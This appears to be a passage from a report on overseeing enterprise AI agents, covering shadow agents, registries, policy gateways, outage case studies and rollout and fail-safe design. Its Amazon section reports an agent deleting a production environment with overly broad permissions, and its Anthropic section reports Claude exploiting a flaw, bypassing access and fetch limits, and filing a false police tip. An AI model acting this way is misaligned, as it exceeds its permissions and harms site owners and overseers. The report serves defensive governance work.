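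The explanation is plausible and has some support, since 21% of studies mention slow IT departments. But the agencies offer it as advice, without measurements, and nobody appears to have measured the effect for AI agents.

Teams may also escape oversight for reasons that faster approval would not address. One participant interviewed for *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a study of critical infrastructure, described employees using approved technology, on data they were allowed to see, in ways that nobody had assessed. Employees who don't realize they need approval won't ask for it, however quick it is. Other teams act alone because they have no shared route to use, as seems to have happened at Uber before it had a gateway.

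A company could test the critics' claim with records it may already have. It would scan for unregistered agents every month and compare the results with how long teams had recently waited for approval. If teams usually had more unregistered agents after their wait grew from half a day to ten days, the critics would have good evidence. A better test would give randomly chosen teams a fast approval route and check whether they hid fewer agents than the rest.

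Until someone does this, slow approval is best treated as one likely cause among several. It is still a good reason to make registration quick, because a two-minute form is a small burden even if it persuades only a few people to register.

### Uber's 2,200 services

Unlike shadow IT, which was hidden from the IT department, microservices were official, yet companies still lost track of them. A microservice is a small program that does one job, runs separately and answers requests from other programs over a network. A shop might have separate microservices for prices, stock and refunds, each with its own team.

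*Introducing Domain-Oriented Microservice Architecture* (Gluck, 2020) describes how Uber split its software into microservices. In about 2012, most of the software was in two large programs, and one mistake could bring everything down. Splitting them up let each team release its own code when it was ready and made it clearer who owned what. By 2020, Uber had about 2,200 critical microservices, and engineers sometimes had to work through around 50 services belonging to 12 teams to find the cause of a problem.

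Most of the trouble came from connections between services. An engineer could know who owned each of the 50 services and still not know which one had slowed the others down. An agent registry has the same limitation if it lists each agent's owner and tools but not which agents pass work to one another, and the bank's information barrier failed at one of these handoffs.

Uber sorted the services into 70 groups called domains, such as fares or map search. Other teams reach a domain through a single entry point, so they don't need to know which services are behind it. Uber arranged the domains in five layers and let each layer depend only on those below it. A failure near the bottom affects more of the company, so engineers can use a domain's layer to judge how widely its failure would spread.

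Gluck reports that new features took 25–50% less time to connect and that platform teams' support costs often fell by a factor of ten. These are early results from an engineer describing his own company's project, and Uber had implemented only about half of the domains. Still, the approach would suit agents. At Uber's average of about 31 services per domain, a company with 1,500 agents would have about 48 groups, and someone in payments could monitor the few dozen agents that handle refunds.

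Uber calculated that half of its microservices were replaced or dropped every 18 months. At that rate, 37% of the entries in a list would be out of date after a year (1 − 0.5^(12/18)). If half of a company's agents were replaced or dropped every six months, the figure would be 75%. Most entries in an annual survey of agents would then be out of date before the next survey, so a registry needs updates from the software that creates and retires agents.

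### How Segment's libraries drifted apart

Twilio's *Goodbye Microservices* (2018) describes a case more relevant to a policy library. Segment, now part of Twilio, collects data about its customers' users and sends it to outside services such as Google Analytics. At first, one queue served every destination, so a fault at one delayed deliveries to all. The engineers gave each destination its own service and later its own code repository.

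The services had a lot in common. For example, each had to find a user's name, which might be under "name", "Name" or "first_name". The engineers put this kind of code in shared libraries, which made new services quick to build. But changing a library then meant testing and releasing dozens of services. Engineers short of time updated the library only in the service they were working on, and eventually every service used a different version.

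Three full-time engineers at Segment were spending most of their time keeping the system running. The company merged more than 140 services into one, with a single version of each library. It made 46 improvements to the shared libraries in the year after the change, compared with 32 under the old arrangement. But a bug in the code for one destination could now crash the service for all of them.

A company that builds its policy engine into each agent, one of the options described earlier, could easily repeat Segment's experience. Suppose the engine has a fault that lets an agent split a $450 refund into three. The platform team fixes it in an afternoon, but each agent keeps the fault until its owners release a new version. If owners update a fifth of the still-faulty agents each week, 41% of all agents will still have the fault after four weeks and 7% after twelve (0.8⁴ and 0.8¹²). In a company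 with 1,500 agents, 7% is about 100, and the platform team may not know which ones.

If teams copy the rules into their agents instead of loading them from a central server, some agents will enforce a new $50 limit while others still allow $200.

Segment's services ended up on different versions of its shared libraries even though one small team maintained all the services. Two hundred product teams with different deadlines would probably do worse. CircleCI, which makes tools for testing and releasing software, has a milder remedy than merging services. It keeps a central file of library versions that work together, and each service refers to that file. Teams still have to make updates, but they change one version number instead of many.

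A gateway largely avoids the problem. If the engine has to run inside the agent, the company could have every agent report its engine's version and have important systems refuse calls from agents whose version is too old. The payments team would then have a strong reason to update.

### What the surveys of agents measure

Most of the figures on unregistered or unmonitored agents come from companies that sell security software. The table compares findings from Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) and Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) with those in SecureWorld's *Your Organization's AI Trust Infrastructure Is Failing, Survey Says* and in reports by Dataconomy and Shadow AI Watch (2026).

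| Company behind the survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Token Security, with the Cloud Security Alliance | 418 respondents | 82% had unknown agents; 68% claimed high visibility of their agents; 65% had an agent security incident in the past year |
| Okta | Chief information security officers | 47% were confident that they could identify all their agents |
| AvePoint | 750 business leaders | 17.6% could not detect whether employees used unapproved AI tools, up from 6.3% a year earlier |
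| Saviynt, with Cybersecurity Insiders | 235 senior security leaders | 92% lacked full visibility of their AI identities; about 75% had found unmonitored, unapproved AI tools with credentials or elevated access |
| Gravitee | 750 executives and 919 technical staff, in two surveys | 47% of deployed agents were not actively monitored or secured |

All five companies sell products for the problem they asked about, and Token Security paid for its survey and helped write the questions. The surveys also asked about different things. An unapproved AI tool may be a chatbot rather than an agent, and a company lacks "full visibility" even if it has lost track of only one agent in a thousand. Gravitee's figure is the hardest to interpret, because people can't count agents they don't know about.

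The Cloud Security Alliance contrasts the 68% of respondents who claimed high visibility with the 65% who had an incident, but a company can have an incident with an agent it sees clearly. Comparing the 68% with the 82% who had unknown agents is more revealing, because at least half of the respondents must have reported both. Even this overlap doesn't necessarily mean their claims of visibility were wrong, since a company that looks hard for unknown agents is more likely to find some.

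Surveys of employees show that unapproved AI use is common, though they mostly concern tools, not agents. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people around the world in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules and 61% had avoided revealing that they used it. ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'* cites Microsoft research in which 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Canale and Soulis also cite a security company's data from almost 10,000 developers' machines, about half of which had at least one MCP server. Some of these servers were missing from their companies' inventories. These data come from inspecting machines rather than asking employees, but an MCP server is not itself an agent.

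### What auditors found in official registers

Government audits are more reliable because the auditors compared registers with other evidence. But the audits cover AI systems of every kind, so they show how well organizations keep registers, not how many agents are missing from them.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the US Congress's audit office, examined the AI inventory at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. In June 2025, 62 of its 126 active entries had at least one problem, such as a missing purpose or status. Eleven systems took a year or more to appear in it. The IRS began one of these, a tool for spotting employees who might be a threat, in November 2022 but did not list it until June 2025. Some AI tools for building criminal cases were missing altogether. The IRS had a process for checking the quality of entries but suspended it in early 2025 after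 staff cuts.

Some gaps came from confusion over what to include. Officials responsible for the missing tools knew about the IRS's AI rules but did not realize the rules covered AI from contractors. New York State may have the same problem. Route Fifty's *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026) reports that state agencies could interpret the reporting rule differently and that it is unclear whether the rule covers bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority.

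The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) looked at ten agencies in New South Wales, Australia, that made significant use of AI or could do so. All ten had an AI register, but four of the registers listed only AI that had gone through a formal assessment. Those four registers leave out systems whose owners skipped the assessment, which are the systems that most need attention.

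### Why registration is not coverage

A registered agent may still act without any check. Suppose 70% of a company's agents are in its registry, and 90% of those send their tool calls through the gateway. If no unregistered agent uses the gateway, the share of agents under its checks is

0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63

The other 37% of agents consists of 30% that nobody registered and 7% that are registered but bypass the gateway. A manager who hears only that 90% of registered agents use the gateway may overestimate total coverage. Connecting the remaining registered agents would raise coverage only to 70%, while registering all the unregistered agents and connecting 90% of them would raise it to 90%.

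Even 63% may overstate the gateway's coverage, because a connected agent can still make some calls directly. If connected agents sent 80% of their calls through the gateway, and all agents were equally busy, the gateway would check about half of all calls. The unchecked calls could also be more dangerous, since people may be most likely to avoid the gateway when they want to do something it would block.

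The company can measure coverage more directly at the systems it most wants to protect. Suppose the shop's payment system recorded 10,000 refunds last month. Employees issued 2,000 of them by hand, and 7,400 match entries in the gateway's log. The other 600 need an explanation, and the courier agent's refunds will be among them. This method works even if nobody knows how many agents exist, but it requires good records, and the shop would have to repeat it for email, customer data and every other important system.

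The shop could then change the payment system's password and give the new one only to the gateway and the staff refund screen. The courier agent would stop working, and its author would probably get in touch within the day. A product team can't do this for the whole company, so there is a strong case for a central team to control the credentials for important systems, whoever writes the refund rules.

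### How to find a shadow agent

If the shop has not yet locked down its payment system, the security team will have to look for the courier agent in other ways.

Network logs may show the engineer's laptop connecting to an AI company's servers. But the engineer also uses an approved coding agent from the same company, and the log entries for the approved and unapproved agents look alike. Canale and Soulis point out that office network logs can miss laptops outside the office and never show models that run entirely on the laptop. Some agents also reach a model through a reseller that the security team would not recognize.

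An inventory of installed software won't help much either. The courier agent is a script of a few dozen lines, so the inventory shows only Python, the ordinary programming tool that runs it.

Credential records show which accounts and passwords have been used on which systems. They are useful here because the agent needs access to do any damage. But if it uses a password that several programs share, its refunds will be mixed up with theirs. If it uses the engineer's own login, its refunds will look like the engineer's work unless someone notices unusual activity, such as forty refunds issued at three in the morning.

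Spending records can reveal a new AI subscription, but they miss free accounts and agents that run on a subscription the company already pays for. In the 48,000-person study, 70% of employees who used AI at work used free public tools. Most of the ten New South Wales agencies did not track the cost of AI centrally. Searching contracts for "AI" can also miss purchases, IRS procurement staff told GAO, because a contract may describe the result the agency wants without mentioning the technology.

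Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, a free program that scans Windows computers every hour for programs that are both connected to a known AI service and running commands on the machine. A detector that looked only for programs that connect to a remote server and run commands would also flag programs that aren't agents, such as software installers.

The test of Agent Detector used one computer, with 12 artificial agents and nine ordinary tasks, each run five times. Some of the ordinary tasks were "twins", which behaved just like an agent but connected to a service with no AI. Two simpler detectors that looked only at behaviour flagged every twin. Agent Detector flagged none, and it found each agent in most of the runs. An agent that worked on and off appeared in only about one scan in three. If scans were independent, the chance of catching it at least once in eight hourly scans would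 still be about 96% (1 − (2/3)⁸). Agent Detector misses agents that run very briefly and can't detect agents that run entirely in the cloud. The test was too small to show how well it would work across a company.

The security team can also ask employees to report their agents. The British agency advises companies not to blame people who use shadow IT, because blame leads their colleagues to hide theirs. Similarly, Agent Detector never blocks an agent, but shows the user a notice about the company's policy. The shop might announce that anyone who registers an agent this month will get help connecting it to the gateway and won't be questioned about how long it has been running.

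A company can estimate how many agents it has missed by comparing the results of two searches. Suppose it finds 100 agents in credential records and 120 through laptop scans, with 60 on both lists. The scans found 60% of the agents in the credential records. If they found the same share of all agents, the total is 120 / 0.6, or 200. The two lists contain 160 different agents, so about 40 remain hidden. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It assumes that the two searches are independent, which is doubtful here because an agent that is hard to find in one way is often hard to find in another, so the real total is probably higher. Even a rough estimate is better than reporting that 90% of agents are registered without trying to count the unregistered ones.

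### Where agents differ from earlier sprawl

Shadow agents may do more harm than most shadow IT. A wrong price in a secret spreadsheet does nothing until somebody acts on it, whereas the courier agent can make payments all night without anyone's involvement. The British agency warns that an attacker who takes over an agent could gain all of its data, services and privileges.

Agents are also quicker to create, and they can create other software. Canale and Soulis argue that this could make shadow IT grow faster than before, and they offer a simple model of how. Let X be the number of unapproved tools in a company this month. Next month's number is

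(1 − δ + σφ)X + ρA

Here δ is the share of tools that the company retires or people abandon each month, φ is the share of tools that are agents, and σ is how many new tools each of those agents creates in a month. A is the number of employees who use unapproved agents, and ρ is how many tools each of them creates. If σφ is greater than δ, the total number of tools grows exponentially.

Suppose a company has 100 unapproved tools, of which 20 are agents, and each agent creates a new tool every two months, adding ten tools in the first month. If agents remain 20% of the total and the company retires only 5% of the tools each month, the total will double in a little over 14 months, even if employees build no more themselves. If the company retires 15% each month, growth eventually stops. Canale and Soulis consider detection so important because the company can't deliberately retire a tool it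 hasn't found.

The model's weak point is σ, which represents how often agents create further tools without a person's involvement. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of it, and they present the model as an argument, not a forecast. If agents rarely create tools this way, the number of shadow agents will grow with the number of people who build them, much as shadow IT did.

A more immediate difference is that a company can end up with an agent that nobody there built or chose. The Audit Office of NSW found that suppliers were adding AI to software that agencies already used. In the critical infrastructure study, one participant said vendors were "effectively turning [features] on". IRS officials did not know that ID.me, a contractor that verifies taxpayers' identities, was using AI.

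Neither faster approval nor a better platform would have revealed that, because nobody at the IRS had anything to submit. A company has to deal with such agents through its contracts, for example by requiring suppliers to announce new AI features and leave them off until someone has reviewed them. According to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*, only one of the ten New South Wales agencies had considered AI in its procurement documents and contracts.

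## One central mistake or many local ones

A company could find every agent and send every tool call through its gateway and still suffer harm, because people sometimes set the wrong limits. A wrong limit in a central policy library applies to every agent at once, while one set under per-team review usually applies only to that team's agents. But per-team review has many more teams setting limits, so there are more chances for mistakes.

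### The same average loss, spread differently

Suppose a company has 100 product teams, each running a hundredth of the business. Each team sets its own rules and has a 1% chance each year of a serious mistake, which harms only that team's share. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. On average, one team a year makes a mistake, so the average yearly loss is 1% of the loss from a company-wide failure.

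If one central group writes all the rules, with the same 1% chance of a serious mistake each year, the average loss is again 1%, but it hits the whole company at once, in about one year in 100. With independent teams, the chance that ten or more make a serious mistake in the same year is below one in ten million. A company that could survive many small losses but not one huge one should therefore prefer the teams.

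The example is unfair to the central group, which can afford specialists that 100 separate teams cannot. If better staffing cuts its risk to 0.25% a year, the average loss falls to a quarter of the teams' figure. Whether that makes up for the concentration depends on how much worse one big failure is than a hundred small ones. If it is *k* times as bad, the central group does better when

0.25% × *k* < 1%

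which means when *k* is under 4. An afternoon in which nobody gets a refund probably qualifies, since most customers can wait. A leak of every customer's record at once might not, if it would close the shop for good. The sum can also go the other way. A central group that understands refunds badly might have a 3% risk, and then it loses on both counts.

The example also understates the risk of per-team review, because it assumes that the teams' mistakes are independent. Product teams copy rules from one another. If 50 of the 100 copied theirs from the same colleague, a mistake in the original would affect half the company, and nobody might know which 50 to warn.

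| Arrangement | Chance of any mistake in a year | Chance of losing half the business or more at once | Average yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent teams | 63% | Practically none | 1% |
| 100 teams, 50 with the same copied rules | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Central library, same risk as one team | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Central library, better staffed | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.25% |

Teams can also fail together because they buy from the same supplier. Google Cloud (2026) reports that on 27 February 2026 a configuration change disrupted a safety filter that serves all of Google's Gemini models. Customers got errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, and the disruption also affected products built on Gemini, including customer service software. Every agent that ran on Gemini would have been at risk even if each team had written its own rules. Per-team review therefore spreads risk only to the extent that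 the teams' rules, models and suppliers differ.

### The blank fields that stopped Google Cloud

A well-documented central failure, though not one involving AI agents, began with a faulty policy entry at Google Cloud, which rents computing and storage to other companies. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full report. Requests to Google Cloud pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that the customer is authorized and within quota (the limit on how much they may use). It does much the same job as the invented shop's policy engine. It failed like this:

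1. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to Service Control for extra quota checks. Engineers released the new code region by region, and nothing went wrong, because the faulty part would run only when a certain kind of policy entry arrived. None did.
2. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, such an entry went into the policy database. Some of its fields were blank by mistake.
3. The database copied the entry to every region in the world within seconds.
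4. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields. The new code had no instructions for handling them, so the program crashed. It restarted, read the same entry and crashed again.
5. Google's engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and knew the cause within 10. They had built an off switch for the feature, which was ready to use after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere after 40.
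6. Smaller regions recovered first. In the large region us-central1, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Google released the code slowly to expose faults while they were still small, but nothing triggered this fault during the release. A policy entry later triggered it, and Google had carelessly released that data without a similar slow rollout.

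The shop's central policy library has the same weakness, because its refund limit is also data that can reach every engine in under a minute. If someone deleted the limit by accident, neither comparison in the Rego rule would hold, and the engine would refuse every refund. If someone replaced it with empty text, the engine would allow every refund, because OPA ranks any text above any number. The second mistake is worse because neither a crash nor a customer complaint would reveal it.

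The outage also disabled some of the tools people needed to respond to it. Google's first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began, because the status page ran on the systems that had failed. GitLab, a Google Cloud customer, hosts software projects. Its *Incident Review* (2025) describes how engineers could not open a support case because the support console was down. Their handbook was offline too, so they struggled to remember whom to call. GitLab spreads its systems over three zones so it can move traffic away from a broken one, but all three failed together.

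Published durations vary because they measure different things. GitLab counted 2 hours and 56 minutes of harm to its own services. thenote.app's *Google Cloud Service Health Updates* (2025) summarizes an early Google statement that gave three hours. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) shows that Google kept the incident open for 7 hours and 27 minutes, by which time the last products had recovered.

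The outage is good evidence of how a central check can fail, because a capable engineering company that had already built an off switch still lost its check worldwide within seconds. A single outage doesn't show how often such failures happen, though, and Service Control protects far more than any company's refunds.

### What happened at Amazon

Amazon's recent troubles are the nearest public examples of local mistakes involving AI tools, but Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about them.

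In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed employees, that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, had caused an AWS outage the previous December. According to the employees' account in Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro ran into a problem while working on its own and decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that it affected one system in parts of mainland China. Kiro normally needs two people's approval to make a change, but it was working with its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times also reported that AI tools had caused at least one other AWS outage.

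Amazon confirmed the December interruption and disputed the rest. It described a brief disruption in one of 39 regions to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, and said no customer had asked about it. It blamed "misconfigured access controls", which it said could have caused the same problem with any tool or with none, and called the report of a second outage entirely false. It also said it now requires peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers use.

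Both explanations can be true. The wide permissions allowed Kiro to delete the environment, and if the employees are right, Kiro decided to do it. Amazon didn't address in its statement whether Kiro made that decision. The permissions matter more to a company dividing up oversight, because it can check them in advance. The damage was also limited to one service in one region, which fits the assumption of small failures in the arithmetic for independent teams.

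The March outages spread further. Amazon's shopping site and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or check prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment", according to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note, seen by the Financial Times, for a meeting about recent failures. The note described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each one affected many systems, and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Financial Times's comparison of the two versions.

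Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, so a person took the final step, as in the Meta incident. Amazon didn't identify the outage in its post, but said that the cause was unrelated to AI and that its own systems had let one team's error have "broader impact than it should have".

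That admission matters because the case for local control assumes that local mistakes stay local. If one local mistake in ten spread to the whole company, the 100 teams in the example would have an average yearly loss of about 11%, not 1%, and a company-wide failure would happen in almost one year in ten. Even if only one mistake in a hundred spread, company-wide failures would be about as common as under the central library, and the company would have the small failures as well. So a company that leaves decisions to its teams depends heavily on limits that the teams do not control, such as which systems each agent can reach.

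The outdated wiki can also spread the same mistake across teams, because an agent in any team could read the same page and give the same bad advice.

### New approval rules, reported and denied

The two sides also disagree about Amazon's response. The Financial Times reported that, under the briefing note, junior and mid-level engineers had to get a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Amazon has no such requirement, and the company wrote in its post that reports of new approval rules for engineers using AI tools are false.

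A second report, from NDTV, cites internal documents seen by Business Insider. It describes a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical retail systems, in which engineers had to get two reviews and document each change before releasing it. Amazon's published correction doesn't mention the reset. Its denial concerns engineers who work with AI tools, so it would be accurate even if Amazon had introduced stricter reviews for every change to the 335 systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. The account of the reset therefore depends on one outlet's reading of internal documents, which Amazon's statement neither confirms nor contradicts.

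If the report is right, Amazon based its stricter reviews on how much damage a system could do, not on whether AI had helped. That seems sensible, since the bad advice from the wiki would have been just as harmful coming from a colleague. It is less clear whether the extra reviews worked. DORA's surveys found no sign that formal outside approval reduces failures, and Amazon does not appear to have published results. Even a fall in outages after the reset would prove little, since the month after an unusually bad one will probably be better regardless.

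### Anthropic turns off the web

Anthropic's problems in 2026 began in separate places and ended with a restriction on all of them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, sorts the incidents into four groups. Its model Claude had

- exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server,
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have,
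- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and
- used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the incidents it had identified did minimal harm and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

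The restriction also covered evaluations in which nothing had gone wrong. If one evaluation in 20 had a problem, the restriction kept 19 harmless ones off the live web to stop that one. This is a real drawback, because a test on a copy of the web may miss what a model does on the live web. But checking each evaluation separately would have taken time, and the people running a test might not have noticed anything odd. A single attempt to shorten a link looks like a quirk, and only someone who compares results from many tests is likely to see a habit of getting around limits.

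In one case that went unnoticed for a long time, Claude submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The tip never reached detectives because a filter treated it as spam, according to Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026). Fortune reported in October that Claude had sent the tip in July. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", Fortune reported. Anthropic had no control over the filter that stopped the tip, and another site might not have had one.

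Delays like this one prolong a mistake, and the yearly percentages don't account for how long a mistake lasts. A central fault that stops everyone's work gets attention within minutes, as Google's did, but a small one can continue for weeks. A central mistake that affects all 100 teams for two hours disrupts 200 team-hours, while a local mistake that affects one team around the clock for ten days disrupts 240. Local control reduces the damage only if someone is watching closely enough to stop small mistakes early.

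The comparison favours central control less when the central mistake is hard to notice. A rule that wrongly allows agents to email customer records outside the company could stay in place across all 100 teams for as long as the false tip lasted. Anthropic's incidents happened largely in tests, some built to push a model hard, so they are a poor guide to how often an ordinary refunds agent would misbehave.

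### Releasing rules in stages

A company can keep a central library and still avoid most of the library's worst failures by changing its agents gradually. Google drew this conclusion for its own systems and promised to copy policy data slowly enough to detect problems, even where the business wants the data updated everywhere immediately.

The shop could send a new rule to the engines that handle a tenth of its refunds, wait, and then extend it to half and finally to all. Suppose this catches 80% of serious mistakes while they affect only a tenth of the business. The central group's average yearly loss falls from 1% to

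1% × (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.28%

which is almost as large an improvement as the better staffing in the earlier example. The chance of a company-wide failure falls to 0.2% a year.

The wait has to be long enough for the mistake to appear. At 10,000 refunds a month, a tenth of the shop's refunds is about 33 a day. If a new rule wrongly refuses 2% of customers, the chance that it wrongly refuses at least one is about 49% on the first day and 87% by the end of the third. Somebody also has to recognize the refusal as a mistake, and that should be the payments team rather than the engineer who wrote the rule.

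Three days is too long to wait when thieves are emptying the refund account and the finance director wants the limit cut to $50 today. A company might let urgent changes go through the stages in minutes if they only make a rule stricter. Stricter rules can also do harm, since an engine that refuses everything stops the business, but the company can usually pay a customer late more easily than it can recover money from a thief.

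Staged rollouts also work badly if the first group is unrepresentative. Google rolled out its new code to every region, but the rollout never exposed the code to the kind of entry that would crash it. The shop's first tenth should include both kettles and washing machines, and both the American and European branches.

### Trial runs and deliberately bad data

Trying a rule on past refunds in flag-only mode is quicker than a staged release. The shop should check the refunds the rule would newly allow as well as those it would newly block, because nobody will complain later about a refund that was wrongly allowed.

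A trial run has two limits. First, the log records that the engine would have blocked a refund, but not what the agent would have done next. It might have asked a person, as intended, or split the refund into smaller ones. Second, past refunds cover only cases that have already occurred. For the same reason, a replay on 11 June 2025 would not have revealed Google's problem with blank fields.

Engineers have to test the system by feeding it bad data on purpose. In an afternoon, they can write a test that rejects a file before publication if a new limit is missing, blank, negative or text. The engine should also keep its last good rules if a new file is invalid. Google said it would improve its testing so that programs handle errors correctly. It also said new features in critical programs would start switched off, so engineers can turn them on for a few internal projects first. It believes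 this last precaution would have exposed the fault before it affected any customers.

A trial run isn't automatically safe either, because a new rule can crash the engine even when the engine is only logging its answers. The shop should run trials in a separate copy of the engine.

### Going back

Google's regions began to recover within about 40 minutes, largely because the feature already had an off switch when it went live. In the Gemini incident, engineers restored the earlier configuration and added capacity. Keeping a policy library under version control makes it easier to restore an earlier configuration, since one command can bring back the previous rules and the engines already check for new files, so they would pick up the change.

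Whoever is on call should be able to restore the previous version alone, without the approvals that a new rule needs, because the previous version has at least worked before. But that person has to know why each recent change was made. If the latest change was the emergency cut to $50, restoring the previous version to fix a typing error would also undo the cut and make the theft possible again.

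Recovery can cause another failure, as it did in us-central1. If 1,500 engines all restart and request their rules in the same second, the server may fail again. The usual fix is for each engine to wait a random time before its first request, and to wait longer after each failed attempt. Spread over a minute, 1,500 requests come to 25 a second. The agents need the same delays, because otherwise thousands of held refunds could reach the payment system as soon as the gateway comes back.

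Restoring the rules doesn't undo what agents did under the bad ones. If the limit was an empty string from nine until noon, the shop has to find every refund that passed during that time. These refunds are easy to find if OPA's decision log is complete, but recovering the money is harder.

### A way in when the gateway is down

An engineer cannot repair the policy server if the only way to reach it is through the failed gateway. GitLab's engineers had a similar problem when the outage took down both their handbook and the console for reporting the outage. GitLab's review recommends keeping emergency procedures and contact details offline or in several places, and setting up ways to contact suppliers without relying on the suppliers' own systems.

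For internal agents, this means an emergency account that can change or bypass the policy engine by a separate route. Because the account can override every rule in the company, using it should require two people and immediately alert the security team, and the password should change afterwards. No agent should be able to use the account, even on an authorized person's behalf. Kiro's wide access came from its operator's permissions, and an agent that inherited an emergency administrator's permissions could do much more than delete one environment.

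The company can also keep a faulty engine from stopping everything. Google plans to divide Service Control into separate parts, so that a fault in one check doesn't block requests that don't need that check. The shop could run its refund rules and email rules on different engines, so that the agent could still tell customers about the delay if there were a mistake in the refund data.

### Allow or refuse when no answer comes

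A check fails open if requests go through while it is broken, and fails closed if they are refused. Google intends Service Control to fail open. That suits a quota check, because a customer who exceeds their quota for an hour does little damage, while refusing everyone's requests stopped businesses around the world. But failing open would be reckless as a general rule for agents.

The choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the share of calls that a working engine would have blocked, *L* the average loss when one of those goes through, and *D* the cost of delaying a legitimate call. Allowing calls during an outage is cheaper on average when

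*q* × *L* < (1 − *q*) × *D*

In an invented example, 1% of refund calls are bad, each bad one costs $300, and delaying a good one costs $2 in annoyed customers. Allowing a refund call then costs $3.00 on average and delaying it costs $1.98, so the shop should hold refunds until the engine is running again. For parcel-arrival lookups, perhaps one call in a thousand is bad, a bad one costs $10, and delaying a good one costs $1. Allowing a lookup costs one cent on average and delaying it costs about $1, so lookups should go through.

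The figure for *q* should reflect conditions during an attack rather than on an ordinary day. An attacker who learns that refunds go through unchecked while the engine is down has a reason to bring it down, and far more than 1% of refunds will then be bad. For the same reason, a company should not announce which checks fail open.

A single setting for the whole engine will be wrong for some of these actions, so the gateway needs a list that it can apply without asking the engine:

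| Action by an agent | While the engine is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look up whether a parcel has arrived | Allow, and log it | A mistake does little harm |
| Draft a reply for an employee to send | Allow | A person reads it first |
| Refund $40 | Hold until the engine returns | The customer can wait a few hours |
| Block a customer's card after a report of theft | Allow | Delay costs more than a wrong block, which staff can reverse |
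| Delete records from a live database | Refuse | Nobody may be able to restore them |

The payments team and the security team would have to write this list together, because the payments team knows how a day's delay affects customers and the security team knows how an attacker would exploit a security gap.

An engine that has only lost contact with the rules server can keep working from its saved rules. The company should set a maximum age for those rules, perhaps a day. Otherwise, an engine that lost its connection in March could still be applying March's limits in June.

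These settings apply only when the engine gives no answer. If it is running normally but giving wrong answers, the gateway will enforce them, and the company again depends on people noticing that the refunds look odd. The platform team can rehearse an outage by switching the engine off for ten minutes on a quiet morning and watching which agents stop, which carry on, and whether the emergency password still works.
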